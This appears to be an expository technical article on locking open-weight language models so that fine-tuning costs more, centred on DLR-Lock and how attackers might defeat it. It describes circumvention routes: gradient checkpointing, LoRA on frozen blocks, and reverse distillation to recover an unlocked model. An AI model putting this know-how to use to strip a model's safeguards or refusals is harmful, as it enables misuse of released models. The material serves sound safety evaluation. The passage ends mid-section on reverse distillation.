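# Compute and memory cost as a barrier to fine-tuning locked AI models

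## Locked models and what an attacker pays

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a model of ordinary size has billions of them. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. People usually modify these models by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples until the model learns a new skill or stops refusing something its developer had trained it to refuse. A locked model is an open-weight model that its provider has altered before release so that it runs as before but takes more compute or memory to fine-tune.

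People often fine-tune open models, mostly for legitimate reasons. In August 2026, Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, listed more than 150,000 derivatives of the Qwen family alone (*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025, since revised). Locks are meant to prevent harmful fine-tuning. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), users have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. The same update puts open models less than a year behind the best closed ones and describes the technical methods for reducing the risk as immature.

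All this adaptation happens because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, the Apple paper that introduced DLR-Lock, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) pretrained some test models on 140 billion tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their fine-tuning runs on those models used 41 million. The arithmetic per token is about the same in both stages, so fine-tuning took roughly 1/3,400 of the computation. The gap is larger for commercial models, which are pretrained on trillions of tokens.

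### What a training run uses

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the model's layers in order, and the model predicts the next token. Each layer consists mostly of matrix multiplications. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and computes the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and calculates, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. Ordinary use of a model requires only the forward pass.

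A forward pass takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token and a backward pass about 4, so training takes roughly 6, compared with 2 for running the model. Training also needs more memory, because the software must keep each layer's intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that layer. The memory that holds these results is called activation memory. When a model is only running, the software can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. DLR-Lock tries to widen this memory gap by replacing certain blocks of a model with long chains of thin layers.

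Gradient checkpointing is a standard remedy for a shortage of activation memory. The software stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Recomputing them once raises the arithmetic from about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token to about 8, an increase of a third.

The optimizer is the rule that turns the output of the backward pass into changes to the weights. Most optimizers keep running averages for every weight, known as the optimizer state, which in a large model can take up more memory than the weights themselves. Plain gradient descent keeps no such averages. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, noted that this saves memory but that the method is brittle and takes a lot of time and compute to tune. The setting that needs tuning is the learning rate,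 which is the size of each step. Training is slow if the steps are too small, and the loss grows out of control if they are too large. The largest safe step depends on how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, used this to design a lock called SpecDef, which raises the curvature.

An attacker can also cut costs with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. Chan and colleagues cite one case in which LoRA cut the number of trained parameters in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by four orders of magnitude, and another in which LoRA and coarser number formats together reduced fine-tuning memory fifteenfold. LoRA mostly saves memory on optimizer state. Much of the activation memory is still needed, because the backward pass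 must go through the frozen layers to reach the added matrices.

The second technique is distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation requires only forward passes through the teacher, with no backward pass, and this limits what any lock can do.

### Costs that come apart

"Cost" can refer to several quantities. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal in this line, separates the cost of data from the cost of compute, and allows compute to be measured in FLOPs, training steps, settings searched or wall-clock time. Peak memory is also a cost, but it acts as a threshold. If a job does not fit on the hardware, the attacker has to rent more hardware or rearrange the job in a way that uses more of another resource. Time can be measured on the clock or in hours of work by graphics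 processors (GPUs). Ten GPUs working for an hour use ten GPU-hours but only one hour of wall-clock time. Adding machines can therefore shorten the wait without lowering the bill, which depends on GPU-hours.

Fine-tuning a locked model can take more GPU-hours than fine-tuning an unlocked one, even when both require the same number of FLOPs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, of which 20 go to the weights, the optimizer state and other things that do not grow with the batch. The unlocked model needs 1 gigabyte of activation memory per training example, so 60 examples fit at once. The locked model needs 6 gigabytes per example, so only 10 fit. Processing 6,000 examples therefore takes 100 rounds for the unlocked model and 600 for the locked one. Each example requires the same arithmetic in both models, so the total FLOPs are equal. But if a round of 10 examples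 takes about as long as a round of 60, the locked model needs about six times the GPU-hours.

The factor of six depends on the assumption, which Sakamoto and colleagues also make in their derivation, that a GPU's speed rises in proportion to the number of examples it handles at once. This is reasonable while the chip has idle capacity, but ten long documents may already keep it fully busy, in which case the smaller batch slows training only a little. The attacker can also use checkpointing. If recomputation brings the memory per example back down to 1 gigabyte, the full batch fits again and the arithmetic rises by a third, so the lock slows training by a factor of about 1.3 instead of six. With the same hardware and the same goal, an attacker who doesn't use checkpointing would then need more than four times as much GPU time as one who does.

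Real measurements also differ depending on the unit. In their main test, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Sakamoto and colleagues found that the locked model took 6.4 times as many FLOPs and 109 times as many GPU-hours to reach equal quality. They warn that the larger number partly reflects slow software that a better-equipped attacker would replace. Both figures are accurate, but readers need to know the unit to interpret either one.

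Data can be an attacker's largest expense. If the attacker needs only ordinary text, a lock that requires five times as many tokens adds only computing time. If the examples are rare or must be written by hand, needing five times as many might end the project. Henderson and colleagues base their two cases on this difference. An attacker with little data cares how well the model performs after a fixed number of examples, while one with plenty cares how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance.

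An attacker also has to search for settings that work, because nobody knows the right learning rate for an unfamiliar model in advance. Each failed attempt uses GPU-hours like any other run. Henderson and colleagues gave their simulated adversary 50 trial runs. If a lock makes nine out of ten runs fail, an attacker who has to find working settings by trial and error will need about ten times as much compute on average, even if the successful run takes no longer than before. This barrier weakens quickly, though. Short trials can rule out bad settings early, and once one person has published settings that work, nobody else has to repeat the search.

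### What the attacker knows and can afford

Sakamoto and colleagues assume an attacker who can read every weight and the whole architecture, controls the entire training process, and knows how the provider built the lock. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

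The comparison with Kerckhoffs's ciphers is a little loose, because a cipher has a secret key and DLR-Lock has none. The provider keeps its training text private, which makes some attacks less efficient, but everything else is public, so the protection has to come from the amount of computation an attack requires. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using a key, by pretraining a model with a private mask that marks which weights take part. In tests on two small models, fine-tuning without the mask gave consistently worse results than fine-tuning a model that had never had one. Sakamoto and colleagues object that an attacker may be able to infer the mask from statistics of the published weights.

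Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which a provider wants to prevent accidental misuse or limit its liability, from a security regime, in which motivated attackers vary in skill and budget. A lock that slows training has some value in the safety regime even if an expert can undo it.

The assumption about money is as important as the one about knowledge. Both groups leave out attackers who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch or to distill one. This exclusion is unavoidable because an attacker who pretrains a new model never touches the locked weights, so nothing the provider did to those weights can affect the cost. Distillation only requires running the locked model forward as a teacher and collecting its outputs. The provider has promised that running the model will keep working, and a lock that stopped people from collecting outputs would also stop them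 from using the model.

No lock can therefore make an attacker spend more than the cheaper of the two routes costs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation beats ordinary training when the student's compute or data stays below a threshold that depends on the student's size, and a teacher already exists or will have other uses. An open-weight model meets the second condition because the attacker can use the published model as the teacher. Above the threshold the advantage disappears, and with enough data or compute, ordinary training produces a model at least as good as the distilled one.

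A lock can't raise the compute needed for fine-tuning much above what it would take to pretrain a comparable model, and that ceiling can be roughly estimated. The Chinchilla rule, a common rule of thumb for pretraining, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, that is 12 billion tokens, or nearly 300 times the 41 million in one of the fine-tuning runs at Apple. No lock on such a model can therefore multiply the FLOPs for that run by more than about 300, unless the original was trained well beyond the rule, as recent models often are, and so takes more compute to match. At 8 billion parameters, the limit is about 3,900. Pretraining compute grows faster than fine-tuning compute as models get larger, so a lock on a larger model can multiply the attacker's compute by more.

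The attacker may also not need to build anything. If someone else has released an equally capable model without a lock, the attacker can download that one instead. Henderson and colleagues raised this objection to restricted access, and it applies equally to locks.

### The locking factor

With these pieces in place, one can say what a lock is supposed to achieve. Write f for the original model and g for the locked one, and let p be the level of performance that the attacker wants on some new task. Let C(s, f, p) be the total cost of bringing f to level p by strategy s, including every failed trial along the way. The locking factor κ is then

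κ = min over s of C(s, g, p) ÷ min over s of C(s, f, p),

where each minimum runs over all the strategies that the attacker could feasibly use. Sakamoto and colleagues count the cost in GPU-hours. A κ of 1 means that the lock does nothing. A κ of 10 means that the best available attack on the locked model costs ten times as much as the best way of fine-tuning the original.

The definition requires utility preservation, meaning that g must perform as f does on every task before any fine-tuning. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, because a provider could overwrite the weights with random numbers and claim a high κ for a useless model. Sakamoto and colleagues also take the condition to limit the model's size and the resources needed to run it. They place no limit on the resources used to apply the lock, because the provider applies it once and every later copy benefits.

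The minimum cost is hard to find because nobody can list all the strategies. Suppose testers fine-tune a locked model in the obvious way, and this costs 100 times as much as fine-tuning the original. The minimum is then at most 100 times, but it may be far lower. Trying another attack can lower the estimate of κ but not raise it, so every measured cost is an upper bound on the true minimum.

This holds only if the figure for the unlocked model is also the true minimum. A careless baseline would overstate the compute and memory needed to fine-tune the unlocked model, and so understate the lock's effect. That error is probably smaller than the error in the locked model's figure, because thousands of people have spent years making ordinary fine-tuning more efficient, while only a few people, mostly its inventors, have worked on a new lock for a few months. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On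 Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined several earlier defences against fine-tuning and concluded that even evaluating them is very difficult and can easily mislead people into thinking a safeguard is more durable than it is.

The figure of 6.4 shows how easily the two kinds of bound get confused. Sakamoto and colleagues call it a floor, and it is one in the sense that it measures arithmetic at equal quality, which faster software will not reduce. But it applies only to direct fine-tuning of the locked model at the four learning rates they tried. Another route could give a lower figure.

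An attacker's average compute per task also depends on the number of tasks, because some strategies need a lot of compute once and little afterwards. Of these, Sakamoto and colleagues worry most about reverse distillation, in which the attacker trains ordinary modules to imitate the locked ones and so recovers a model without the lock. They estimate that this takes as much compute as about 50 or more ordinary fine-tuning runs for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, roughly a fifth of a pretraining run under the Chinchilla rule. If the recovered model then fine-tunes like the original, an attacker with one task needs the compute of 51 runs instead of 1. The average falls to 6 runs per task over ten tasks and 1.5 over a hundred. Anyone who downloads the recovered model needs only the ordinary amount of compute to fine-tune it, so κ is 1 for that user.

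Chan and colleagues described ways for groups to split the cost of fine-tuning among many members, and groups could split the cost of a recovery in the same way. Even if κ is high for a lone attacker with a single purpose, it may be low for a community that shares files, and open-weight models circulate in such communities.

### From self-destruction to locking

Researchers were trying to make models harder for attackers to fine-tune before the word "lock" was used for this. Henderson and colleagues had proposed self-destructing models by 2022, and their paper appeared in print the following year. They wanted a model that stayed useful for other tasks but resisted adaptation to a known harmful one so strongly that an adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". They defined the attacker's compute saving as a difference rather than a ratio: the compute needed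 to reach performance level p from random weights, minus the compute needed to reach it from the published weights. For a harmful task they wanted this saving to be zero, so that the published weights would give the attacker no advantage over training from scratch. They did not test this compute measure, and their experiment measured only how much data an attacker would need.

Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues (2025), in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, brought in the language of locks with a workshop paper on an early version of SpecDef. The change of word went with a change of target. A self-destructing model blocks tasks that its developer has named in advance and has data for. The lock of 2025 was global, and its designers meant it to make training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task whatever. They compared it to digital rights management, the technology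 that restricts the copying of films and music, and to the laws against circumventing it. Sakamoto and colleagues kept the name "model locking" and the global aim, and added the ratio κ. (Engineers in hardware security use the same phrase for something else, a neural network that works properly only with a secret key stored in a tamper-proof chip.)

A global lock makes all fine-tuning harder, so the provider doesn't have to foresee every misuse, but legitimate users are affected too. A hospital adapting a model to its own records would need the same multiple of the usual compute and memory as someone trying to remove the model's refusals, and would probably be less willing to accept it.

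## The memory argument, derived from how training works

DLR-Lock is also a global lock. The argument for it is that training needs activation memory that ordinary use does not, whichever optimizer or dataset the attacker picks. Sakamoto and colleagues use this difference to derive a lower bound on the GPU-hours an attacker needs. The bound follows from its assumptions, but one of them is that the attacker doesn't use gradient checkpointing.

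### Why training has to keep its intermediate results

The simplest example is a layer with a single weight w, which multiplies an input x to give y = wx. When the model is only being run, the software can overwrite x once it has computed y. Training also requires the rate at which the loss changes with w, which by the chain rule is x times the rate at which the loss changes with y. That second rate depends on the later layers and only becomes available in the backward pass, so x has to stay in memory until then. In a deep network, the first layer's inputs stay in memory longest because the backward pass reaches that layer last.

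Much of DLR-Lock's design follows from a difference in what the backward pass needs for matrix multiplications and for nonlinear functions. For a matrix multiplication, it needs the stored input only to train the matrix. If the attacker freezes the matrix, the backward pass needs only the matrix itself, which is in memory anyway. The slope of a nonlinear function varies from point to point, so the backward pass needs the exact input the function received, even if the function has nothing to train.

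Activation memory was an engineering problem long before anyone used it to lock models. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) calculated how much activation memory one layer of an ordinary transformer uses during training. At 2 bytes per value, the layer stores 34 bytes per token per unit of the model's width, plus an attention term that grows with the length of the text. The feed-forward part, which DLR-Lock replaces, accounts for 19 of those 34 bytes.

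### The block and its replacement

Modern language models consist of a stack of transformer blocks, each with two main parts. Attention mixes information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes every token separately. In the Qwen and Llama families of models, the feed-forward part computes

FFN(x) = W_down((W_up x) ⊙ σ(W_gate x)).

Here x is the vector of d numbers that represents one token, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function σ is SiLU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. W_up and W_gate each widen the vector from d entries to d_ff, and W_down brings it back to d. Before this calculation, RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and applies a learned scale. Afterwards, a residual connection adds the original vector to the result. Qwen3-0.6B, the Alibaba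 model that Sakamoto and colleagues used for their main test, has 28 blocks with d = 1,024 and d_ff = 3,072. Each feed-forward part therefore holds 3 × 1,024 × 3,072 weights, or about 9.4 million.

DLR-Lock replaces the normalisation, the feed-forward part and the residual connection together with a DLR-Net, short for deep low-rank residual network. This is a chain of L thin layers, each of which computes

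h_next = h + αUσ(V·RMSNorm(h)).

The layer normalises the incoming vector h, and the matrix V compresses it from d entries to a much smaller number r, the rank. The layer applies SiLU to those r numbers, the matrix U expands them back to d, and a single trained number α scales the result before the layer adds it to h. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, r is 32, which is 1/32 of the model's width, d. The vector h keeps all d entries from one layer to the next and accounts for most of the memory.

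The design uses a low rank so that more layers fit within a fixed parameter count. A thin layer contains 2dr weights in U and V, plus about d more for the scale in RMSNorm. With d = 1,024 and r = 32, that is roughly 66,600 weights, so 141 thin layers fit within the 9.4 million weights of the original part. Halving the rank roughly doubles the depth. For a model of 1.7 billion parameters, Sakamoto and colleagues built versions that ranged from rank 64 with 142 layers to rank 4,096 with 2. Because the parameter count stays the same, the weights take up the same memory and the forward pass needs about the same number of FLOPs, although a long chain of small multiplications runs more slowly than a few large ones. They ruled out a design with three matrices in each thin layer because the same parameter count would have allowed only 95 layers.

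No formula converts a wide, shallow block into a narrow, deep one, so the provider has to train the DLR-Nets to imitate the blocks they replace. The first phase is module-wise regression. The provider runs text through the original model, records the vectors that enter and leave each feed-forward block, and trains the corresponding DLR-Net to produce the same output from the same input. The training minimises the squared error divided by the squared length of the correct output, since some blocks produce much longer vectors than others. Every α starts at zero, so an untrained DLR-Net passes its input through unchanged. Each DLR-Net trains separately, so the 28 jobs can run in parallel and none needs the memory of the whole model. In the main test, this phase took 500,000 steps of 4,096 tokens.

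The small errors of the 28 imitations compound when they run in sequence. After the first phase, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 182 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 21.5 for the original. The provider reduces this error in the second phase, logit distillation. Logits are the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. The provider freezes everything except the DLR-Nets and trains them jointly to match the whole model's predictions to the original's on the 1,000 tokens the original rates most likely. After 100,000 steps, the perplexity had fallen to 23.4. This phase requires the provider to train through the full locked model, so the provider faces the same memory shortage as an attacker. Sakamoto and colleagues overcame it with gradient checkpointing.

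### Counting the stored values

The formula for a thin layer determines how many values training must store for each token. Computing the gradient for α requires the output of U, which is d values. The gradient for U requires the r values that SiLU outputs, and backpropagating through SiLU requires its r inputs. The gradient for V requires the normalised vector, which is another d values, and backpropagating through RMSNorm requires h, which is d more. The total is 3d + 2r values per token, or about 3d because r is small.

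If the attacker freezes the DLR-Nets and trains only the rest of the model, the software no longer has to train α, U or V, so it no longer needs three of the five items. It still needs the inputs of SiLU and RMSNorm, a total of d + r values. Freezing saves about two thirds of the memory, but the remaining memory use still grows with every added layer.

The normalisation step accounts for nearly all of the values that a frozen layer must still store. RMSNorm divides a vector by a measure of its size, so the effect of a small change in h depends on h, and the backward pass needs all d entries. Without RMSNorm, the layer's only nonlinear step would be SiLU, which acts on r numbers, and a frozen layer in the 0.6-billion-parameter model would have to keep 32 values per token instead of 1,056. Sakamoto and colleagues tested how much normalisation helps with imitation by removing it from the DLR-Nets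 for an early, a middle and a late block. The error more than quadrupled in the early block, rose by about a tenth in the middle one and fell slightly in the late one. They ran each case once and advise against drawing conclusions from differences under about 10%. The memory argument therefore depends on RMSNorm, although the evidence that it helps with imitation is mixed.

Sakamoto and colleagues used a batch of four passages of 2,048 tokens each, or 8,192 tokens. With 28 blocks of 141 layers and 2 bytes per value, the frozen DLR-Nets hold 8,192 × 28 × 141 × 1,056 × 2 bytes for this batch, or about 68 GB. Full training keeps 3,136 values per layer instead of 1,056, which raises the total to about 203 GB. The table compares these totals with two other cases. Its first row uses the same counting method for the original feed-forward part, which keeps 2d + 4d_ff values. All the figures are calculated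 rather than measured.

| Feed-forward parts of Qwen3-0.6B | Values kept per token in each block | Memory for 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, full training | 14,336 | 6.6 GB |
| DLR-Nets, frozen | 148,896 | 68 GB |
| DLR-Nets, frozen, if they had no RMSNorm | 4,512 | 2.1 GB |
| DLR-Nets, full training | 442,176 | 203 GB |

Sakamoto and colleagues put the frozen case at "on the order of 70 GB", which agrees with the 68 GB here. They give the figure to explain a failed experiment. They froze the original weights and trained only small LoRA matrices in the attention parts. Without checkpointing, every run ran out of memory on an 80 GB NVIDIA H100 during the forward pass, because the DLR-Nets left only about 12 GB for the weights, the attention results and everything else. In full training, the DLR-Nets' stored values would fill two and a half H100s.

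At 0.6 billion parameters, an attacker who wants to store everything can still reduce the batch to one passage of 2,048 tokens. The DLR-Nets then need about 51 GB, which leaves room for the rest of the model on one 80 GB processor. At 8 billion parameters, even one passage does not fit. That model has 36 blocks with d = 4,096, r = 128 and L = 143, and by the same arithmetic one passage takes about 89 GB with the DLR-Nets frozen and 265 GB in full training.

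### From memory to GPU-hours

Proposition 3.1 in the DLR-Lock paper converts the extra memory into a locking factor, κ = Ω(d/r). The Ω means that κ grows at least in proportion to d/r, with an unspecified constant.

In the proof, the DLR-Net's depth L is proportional to d_ff/r at a fixed parameter count. The number of values stored is proportional to d_ff in the original feed-forward part and to dL in the DLR-Net, so the DLR-Net stores more by a factor proportional to d/r. As in the earlier example with an 80-gigabyte GPU, the micro-batch (the number of tokens that fit on the processor at once) shrinks by the same factor if the feed-forward activations take up most of the memory. GPU-hours then grow by that factor too if the processor's speed is proportional to the micro-batch.

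The ratio d/r is 32 for the 0.6-, 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models because Sakamoto and colleagues increased the rank r in proportion to d to keep the depth near 140. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect a stronger lock on a larger model built this way.

The unspecified constant also matters. The table gives a ratio of about 31 for the feed-forward parts alone, close to d/r, but the ratio for the whole model is much smaller. Sakamoto and colleagues measured a peak of 37.6 GB for the unlocked model at this batch. If weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 5 to 10 GB of that, at 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, then roughly 30 GB grows with the batch, and the feed-forward parts account for only 6.6 GB of it. Replacing those 6.6 GB with 203 GB raises the memory per token by a factor of seven or eight. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that feed-forward activations do not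 dominate the unlocked model's memory at this size, and the proposition requires that they do.

The proposition assumes that the locked and unlocked models need equal numbers of training tokens, which Sakamoto and colleagues call conservative because the unfamiliar architecture may slow learning. Their fine-tuning runs mostly support this. In the main test, the locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the unlocked one to reach the same loss, although on a simple sentiment task both models needed about the same number of steps. The locked model's need for extra tokens does not appear to come from depth, which would make it a separate effect from the growth in memory. When the researchers fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter versions, a control whose DLR-Nets had a single wide layer levelled off at the same loss as the version with 142 layers.

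The assumption about speed is weaker. JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a guide to the performance of AI chips, explains the limit in terms of arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. At low intensity the chip spends its time waiting for data, and at high intensity it is limited by its arithmetic. When B tokens pass through a d × r matrix at 2 bytes a value, the intensity is

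1 ÷ (1/B + 1/d + 1/r).

When B is small, the intensity rises nearly in proportion to B, and the assumption is reasonable. Once B is far above r, the rank r limits the intensity. With d = 1,024 and r = 32, the formula gives 30.6 FLOPs per byte for a batch of 2,048 tokens and 30.9 for 8,192, so quadrupling the batch raises the intensity by about 1%.

An attacker can therefore process one passage at a time, add up the gradients from four passages and then update the weights. This is called gradient accumulation. It produces the same update as a batch of four and should lose little speed on the thin multiplications. However, a processor takes a fixed amount of time to start each operation, and the locked model contains thousands of small operations. Larger batches spread that fixed time over more tokens, so speed depends on batch size in untuned software. Compilation removes much of this overhead,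 so the assumption that speed depends on batch size fits a compiled model less well.

### What gradient checkpointing changes

The argument depends most on the third assumption, that the attacker stores every activation. The locking factor is determined by the feasible attack that uses the fewest resources, but the proposition covers only one attack. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge this restriction by describing the result as cost amplification under "naive fine-tuning" and discussing checkpointing separately.

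*Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016), by Tianqi Chen and colleagues, applied gradient checkpointing, a technique already known in automatic differentiation, to deep networks in general. The software saves some intermediate results, called checkpoints, and recomputes the others one segment at a time, starting from the nearest checkpoint. *Optimal Gradient Checkpoint Search for Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2018) gives the total memory as the sum of the saved checkpoints and the largest segment that the software recomputes at one time. For a network of n similar layers in k segments, this is proportional to k + n/k, which is smallest when k is √n. Memory then grows with √n instead of n, a result that *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) also gives. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) reports that the technique does not affect the accuracy of the trained model.

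Checkpointing nearly removes the memory problem for the locked Qwen3-0.6B. If the software saves only the vector entering each DLR-Net, these vectors take about 0.5 GB for 8,192 tokens and 28 blocks. Rerunning one DLR-Net at a time takes another 7.2 GB, so the total is under 8 GB instead of 203 GB. Placing a checkpoint after every 63 of the 3,948 thin layers would reduce the total to a little over 4 GB.

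The measured figures are consistent with this arithmetic. Replacing the original feed-forward activations with the saved vectors would lower the peak from the unlocked model's 37.6 GB to about 31.5 GB. With checkpointing inside each DLR-Net, the whole locked model peaked at 31.8 GB in full training. The additional 7.2 GB probably doesn't add to the peak because the software recomputes a DLR-Net's results only after it has freed the memory used for the model's output scores. The comparison slightly favors the locked model, since its owner could also have used checkpointing on the unlocked one. Sakamoto and colleagues warn that one level of checkpointing might not be enough in every configuration, in which case an attacker would have to recompute more, shorten the passages or add processors.

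Saving this memory raises the attacker's arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, a factor of 4/3, as with any model. If the attacker has frozen the DLR-Nets, the count for those parts starts at 4, because the software can skip the weights' gradients, which take half of the backward pass's arithmetic. Saving the memory then raises that count to 6, a factor of 3/2, which is still no more arithmetic than ordinary full training.

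Measurements on ordinary models suggest that the factor of 4/3 is realistic for wall-clock time too. Korthikanti and colleagues expected full recomputation to add 33% to the time for one layer of a model with 22 billion parameters, and measured 39%. They attribute the difference to an optimisation that had made the original backward pass unusually fast. For models with 530 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the overhead was 36%.

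Even a factor of 4/3 overstates the extra arithmetic if the attacker recomputes only the DLR-Nets. In Qwen3-0.6B, they hold about 263 million of the model's 596 million parameters, and recomputing them alone increases the arithmetic of the whole run by about 15%. Sakamoto and colleagues multiplied the token ratio of 4.8 from their main test by 4/3 to get their FLOP ratio of 6.4. With a 15% increase instead, the FLOP ratio would be about 5.5.

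Some intermediate results take far less computation to recompute than others. For GPT-3, Korthikanti and colleagues calculated that recomputing selected parts of attention would save 70% of the activation memory while adding 2.7% more FLOPs. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a similar method, recomputing normalisations and activation functions, which halved the memory of each block with no loss of speed. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that a more fine-grained choice of what to recompute shortened each training step from 28.9 to 26.9 seconds on 1,024 processors.

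The same kind of saving is possible in the thin layers of a DLR-Net. Of the 3d + 2r values, the normalised vector and the output of SiLU take little compute to recalculate from values that the software stores anyway. The output of U, scaled by α, is the difference between two successive versions of h, which are both in memory. In principle, this reduces storage for full training to d + r values per layer, or from 203 GB to 68 GB in the example, without rerunning any matrix multiplications. Another method would recover each layer's input from its output and store almost nothing. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* describes networks that work this way, but they need specially designed reversible blocks. A DLR-Net does not have these, so an attacker would have to replace the locked architecture first.

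Once the attacker uses checkpointing, the bound no longer depends on the ratio d/r. Doubling the depth at a fixed parameter count no longer doubles the estimated overhead, because the software reruns the same number of multiplications once at either depth. This adds at most about a third to the arithmetic, and an attacker with a small model or enough processors can avoid some or all of it. Training still needs a minimum amount of memory, but the lock hardly raises it. For one passage on the 8-billion-parameter model, checkpointing each DLR-Net reduces 265 GB of stored values to about 8 GB. Full training of that model needs well over 60 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, whether or not it is locked.

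A lock with a large κ would therefore have to get most of it from two effects that the proposition leaves out. One is slower learning, which increases the number of tokens needed. The other is the time a processor takes to run thousands of thin layers in sequence, each of which reads and writes full-width vectors but does little arithmetic on them. Even after compilation, Sakamoto and colleagues found that a training step took about five times as long on the locked 0.6-billion-parameter model as on the original, a far larger increase than recomputation alone would cause.

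## Tests with attackers who know how the lock works

An attacker who has a model's weights can choose how to adapt it, so a lock's strength depends on the method that works with the least compute and memory. Sakamoto and colleagues give a toy example in which a network applies two matrices one after the other. Dividing one by 100 and multiplying the other by 100 leaves their product unchanged, so the network runs exactly as before. They trained such a pair, each 64 × 64, to reproduce a fixed target matrix. With plain gradient descent, the loss diverged at two of three learning rates, and at the third it stayed orders of magnitude above what an unscaled pair reached. That test alone would greatly overstate the lock's strength. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, training converged at all three rates, though more slowly than without the scaling. An attacker who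 knows about the scaling can also undo it with almost no computation, which leaves κ at about 1.

Testers therefore have to search for effective attacks as hard as an attacker would. *TamperBench* (2026), a stress test of 21 open-weight models, runs 40 trials to find settings for each attack and reports the worst result across all attacks. Sakamoto and colleagues know DLR-Lock better than anyone, but they ran only a short search, trying three to five learning rates for each way of fine-tuning it.

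All their attacks target the locked Qwen3-0.6B. The fine-tuning attacks train it on Wikipedia articles for 5,000 steps, the same 41 million tokens as in the main test, with three random seeds for each setting.

### Cheaper ways to fine-tune the locked model

Since the DLR-Nets add the extra computation and memory use, an attacker might freeze them and train only the rest of the model. This saves arithmetic and some memory, but the backward pass must still go through the thin layers to reach the attention weights. Leaving the DLR-Nets out of the backward pass would avoid that computation, but earlier layers would then get gradients that omit the blocks' contribution. Sakamoto and colleagues expect this bias to degrade training, but they report no run that measures how much.

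The paper tested freezing only in combination with LoRA, adding rank-16 matrices to the attention layers and trying five learning rates. The best LoRA run reached a loss of 2.638, compared with 2.499 for full fine-tuning of the locked model and 2.337 for the unlocked model. The LoRA runs were faster than full fine-tuning of the locked model but much slower than fine-tuning the unlocked one.

This comparison lacks a control, because the 2.337 comes from full fine-tuning and there is no result for LoRA on the attention parts of the unlocked model. Such a small update would probably fall short of full fine-tuning there too, so part of the 0.3 gap may come from LoRA rather than the lock.

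Using LoRA, the attack may have improved the locked model about 70% as much as full fine-tuning improved the unlocked one. This estimate assumes that the fine-tuning runs started from the two models' perplexities on Wikipedia articles before fine-tuning, 21.5 and 23.4, which correspond to losses of about 3.07 and 3.15. That improvement may be enough for an attacker with a modest goal.

LoRA saves much less on the DLR-Nets because their matrices are already thin. A 1,024 × 32 matrix has 32,768 weights, and a rank-16 addition to it has 16,896, about half as many. For a 1,024 × 3,072 matrix in the original feed-forward part, a rank-16 addition would be about 2% of the matrix's size.

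The learning-rate schedule might also have explained some of the gap in loss between the locked and unlocked models. In the main test, the rate rose briefly and then fell gradually until the end of the run, but a model that learns slowly might need large steps for longer. Sakamoto and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a constant rate after the initial rise. At the two learning rates where the locked model had trained stably in the main test, its best loss was 0.16 and 0.14 above the unlocked model's, compared with 0.17 and 0.16 under the original schedule.

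| Model and method | Best loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked, full fine-tuning | 2.337 | 10.4 |
| Unlocked, constant learning rate | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| Locked, full fine-tuning | 2.499 | 12.2 |
| Locked, constant learning rate | 2.51 | 12.3 |
| Locked, LoRA on attention | 2.638 | 14.0 |

The constant learning rate made the locked model less stable. At a rate of 0.00003, its loss fell to a low of 2.51 by step 4,100 and then rose to 3.91. An attacker who saves copies during the run can still use the one with a loss of 2.51. The test rules out one explanation for the gap, but it did not change the optimizer or the batch size.

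### Recovering an unlocked model

Reverse distillation is the main threat to DLR-Lock because an attacker only has to do it once and can then share the result. The attacker copies the unchanged weights, including attention, from the locked model and relearns only the feed-forward blocks. The locked model only runs forward, so its extra activation memory, unstable training and slow backward pass do not hinder this attack.

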